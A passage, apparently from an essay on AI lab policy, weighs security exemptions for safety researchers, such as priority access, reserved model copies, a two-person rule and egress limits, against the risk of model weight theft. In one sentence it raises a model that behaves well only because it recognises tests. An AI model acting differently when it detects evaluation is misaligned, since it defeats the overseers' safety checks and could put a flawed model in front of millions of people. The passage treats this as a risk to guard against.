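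Delaying the safety team's work can also be more dangerous than theft of the weights when the laboratory is about to release the model. If the team can't finish checking whether the model behaves well only because it recognises tests, the laboratory may release a flawed model to millions of people. It could instead postpone the release and lose money and perhaps its lead, but that wouldn't necessarily make anyone less safe.

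Theft would do more harm if the model could help someone build a weapon or carry out serious cyberattacks, and nothing similar were freely available. Even a few months with such a model could let a thief do damage that later interpretability research would not undo. Theft would also do more harm than the four-month example suggests if the thief used the model to speed up their own AI research. The laboratory might then cut its safety work short in response, and lose the time that the exemption had saved.

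A laboratory could therefore set exemptions for each model and reconsider them as other models catch up. For a new model with dangerous abilities, it could give safety teams priority, security engineers and a reserved copy of the model, but keep the two-person rule and the egress limit. Once openly available models had the same abilities, it could let safety researchers work on the original one with few restrictions. This wouldn't help them study the newest model, and Braun was most worried about losing access to that one.
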